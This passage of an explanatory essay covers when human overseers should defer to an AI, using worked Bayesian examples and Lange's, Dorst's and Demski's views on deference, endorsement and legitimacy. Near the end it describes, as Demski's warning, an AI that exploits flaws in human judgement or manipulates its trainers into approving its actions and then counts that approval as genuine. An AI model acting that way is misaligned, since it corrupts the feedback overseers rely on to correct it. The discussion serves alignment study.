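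The two standards can also conflict. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of a certain kind of question, and a human reviewer objects to 90% of its false claims and 10% of its true ones. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are false and 9,800 are true. The reviewer objects to 180 of the false claims and 980 of the true ones. Because so few of the claims are false, one she objects to is still about 84% likely to be true (980 out of 1,160), even though she is a fairly good reviewer.

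If the AI were wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewer would object to 2,700 false claims and 700 true ones. A claim would then be about 79% likely to be false after an objection. The table shows how many wrong decisions an overseer would make under two simple policies:

| AI's error rate | Chance that a claim is true after an objection | Wrong decisions per 10,000 if she always accepts | Wrong decisions per 10,000 if she rejects after an objection |
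|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 21% | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Lange calls the policy of always accepting *AI preemptionism*, the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Its supporters argue that if the AI is more reliable than the person, considering her own reasons as well can only lower accuracy. The top row partly supports them, since an overseer who accepted every objection would make five times as many mistakes.

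But an overseer who weighs both pieces of evidence would also accept the claims in the top row, and in the bottom row she would reject those that drew an objection. She also keeps information that she would lose by deferring outright. With the 2% AI, the 1,160 disputed claims include 180 of the 200 false ones, so checking under 12% of the claims more closely could catch up to 90% of the errors. If accepting a false claim is 20 times as bad as rejecting a true one, which is plausible for a reactor, she should reject the disputed claims even though most of them are true.

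Lange prefers to treat an AI's verdict as one reason among others. On his account, a person should defer to an AI with a proven advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

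None of these clearly applies to the 2% AI, because the reviewer is less reliable than the AI, and the AI may already have considered her point. Under Lange's rule, the overseer should then defer, and she could miss the benefit of rechecking the disputed claims. The advantage of his list is that she can use it without knowing any error rates.

In practice, she would have to estimate the rates, and the AI's error rate depends on which class of questions she counts. The reviewer's 90% may also be too high for an AI trained on the approval of people like her. An objection that points to a specific mistake can be much stronger evidence than these averages suggest, because other people can check it.

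The overseer can also use the reviewer's objections to judge the AI's record, and the AI's record to judge the reviewer. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be wrong 2% or 30% of the time. A single objection raises the chance that the AI is the worse one to about 75%, and leaves the disputed claim only about 37% likely to be true. If she instead knows that only 200 of the 10,000 claims are false and the reviewer objects to 1,160, at least 960 of the objections must be mistaken, whatever she believed about the reviewer beforehand.

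### Deferring to an expert without copying it

An overseer can also hand a decision to an expert without adopting the expert's exact opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) studies "modest" experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. The most popular principles of deference become inconsistent when applied to modest experts, and the usual fix lets people defer to someone they regard as an anti-expert. The paper proposes instead that people defer to an expert when they prefer to make any decision using the expert's opinions rather than their own, and shows that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than their own.

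*Local Trust*, a LessWrong post, applies the idea to an expert who is overconfident when she is 75% sure. Letting her decide can still be better, as long as one makes that choice before hearing her opinion.

For example, suppose an AI gives claims a 5%, 25%, 75% or 95% chance of being true, each equally often. Its 5% and 95% figures are accurate, but 30% of the claims it puts at 25% are true, and 70% of those it puts at 75%. Suppose also that a bet on a claim costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if the claim is true. Using its own figures, the AI would bet on the claims it puts at 75% and 95%, losing an average of 2 cents per bet on the first group and gaining 23 cents on the second. An overseer who could only put every claim at 50% would never bet, so she does better by letting the AI decide. But if she hears that the AI puts a claim at 75%, she should put its chance at 70%.

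### Endorsement and legitimacy

The alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, uses *endorsement* for the stronger relation, in which one person would adopt another's belief on learning it. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim $H$ if

$$P_{\text{Alice}}(H \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(H) = p) = p.$$

The overseer in the betting example endorses the AI when it gives 95% but not when it gives 75%. People don't even endorse all of their own future opinions. A year from now, a person will probably know more about most subjects but less about what she ate for lunch yesterday, and she wouldn't endorse the opinions she will have when drunk.

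People can be wrong about what to endorse, so Demski uses *legitimacy* for the ideal that endorsement aims at, which is reasoning that deserves trust. Demski's long, tentative list of its features includes valid logic, an explanation that many people find convincing, a method that has rarely led people astray, and no steering towards a chosen conclusion. A person can check some of these in the argument, while others concern whether the method tends to reach the truth. Demski suspects that no simple theory covers them all.

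Demski warns against building an AI to maximise endorsement. An AI that was very good at predicting what people would endorse, and searched for the option they would endorse most, would probably find a flaw in their judgement. The same problem arises when someone picks the best-looking argument out of a thousand. One partial remedy is to *quantilise*, which means choosing at random among fairly high-scoring options instead of taking the best. Demski hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy could work with people to improve it. But overlooking even a few ways of manipulating people could be catastrophic, so somebody would have to show that a roughly correct idea is safe enough to start from.

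An AI faces a similar question about whether to trust people, because their approval is good evidence only while they are judging well. Suppose an AI endorses whatever its trainers will later conclude. It would shut down on Tuesday if it foresaw that they would wish on Wednesday that it had already done so, which seems safe. But it could also manipulate them into approving of what it did and then treat their approval as genuine. Demski wants AIs to learn not to count feedback obtained by manipulation.

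One commenter on the post objects that ideas of legitimacy conflict between people, and can conflict even within one person. People who started from different ideas of legitimacy might improve their reasoning by their own standards and end up disagreeing permanently. The objection is weak for the cooling system, because engineers mostly agree about arithmetic and measurement, and tests can settle much of the rest. It is much stronger for whether the risk to the reactor's neighbours is acceptable. Demski's list includes both expert consensus and democratic process, and the neighbours could vote against a reactor that the experts consider safe enough. An argument for running it might then be legitimate by the experts' standards but not by the neighbours'.
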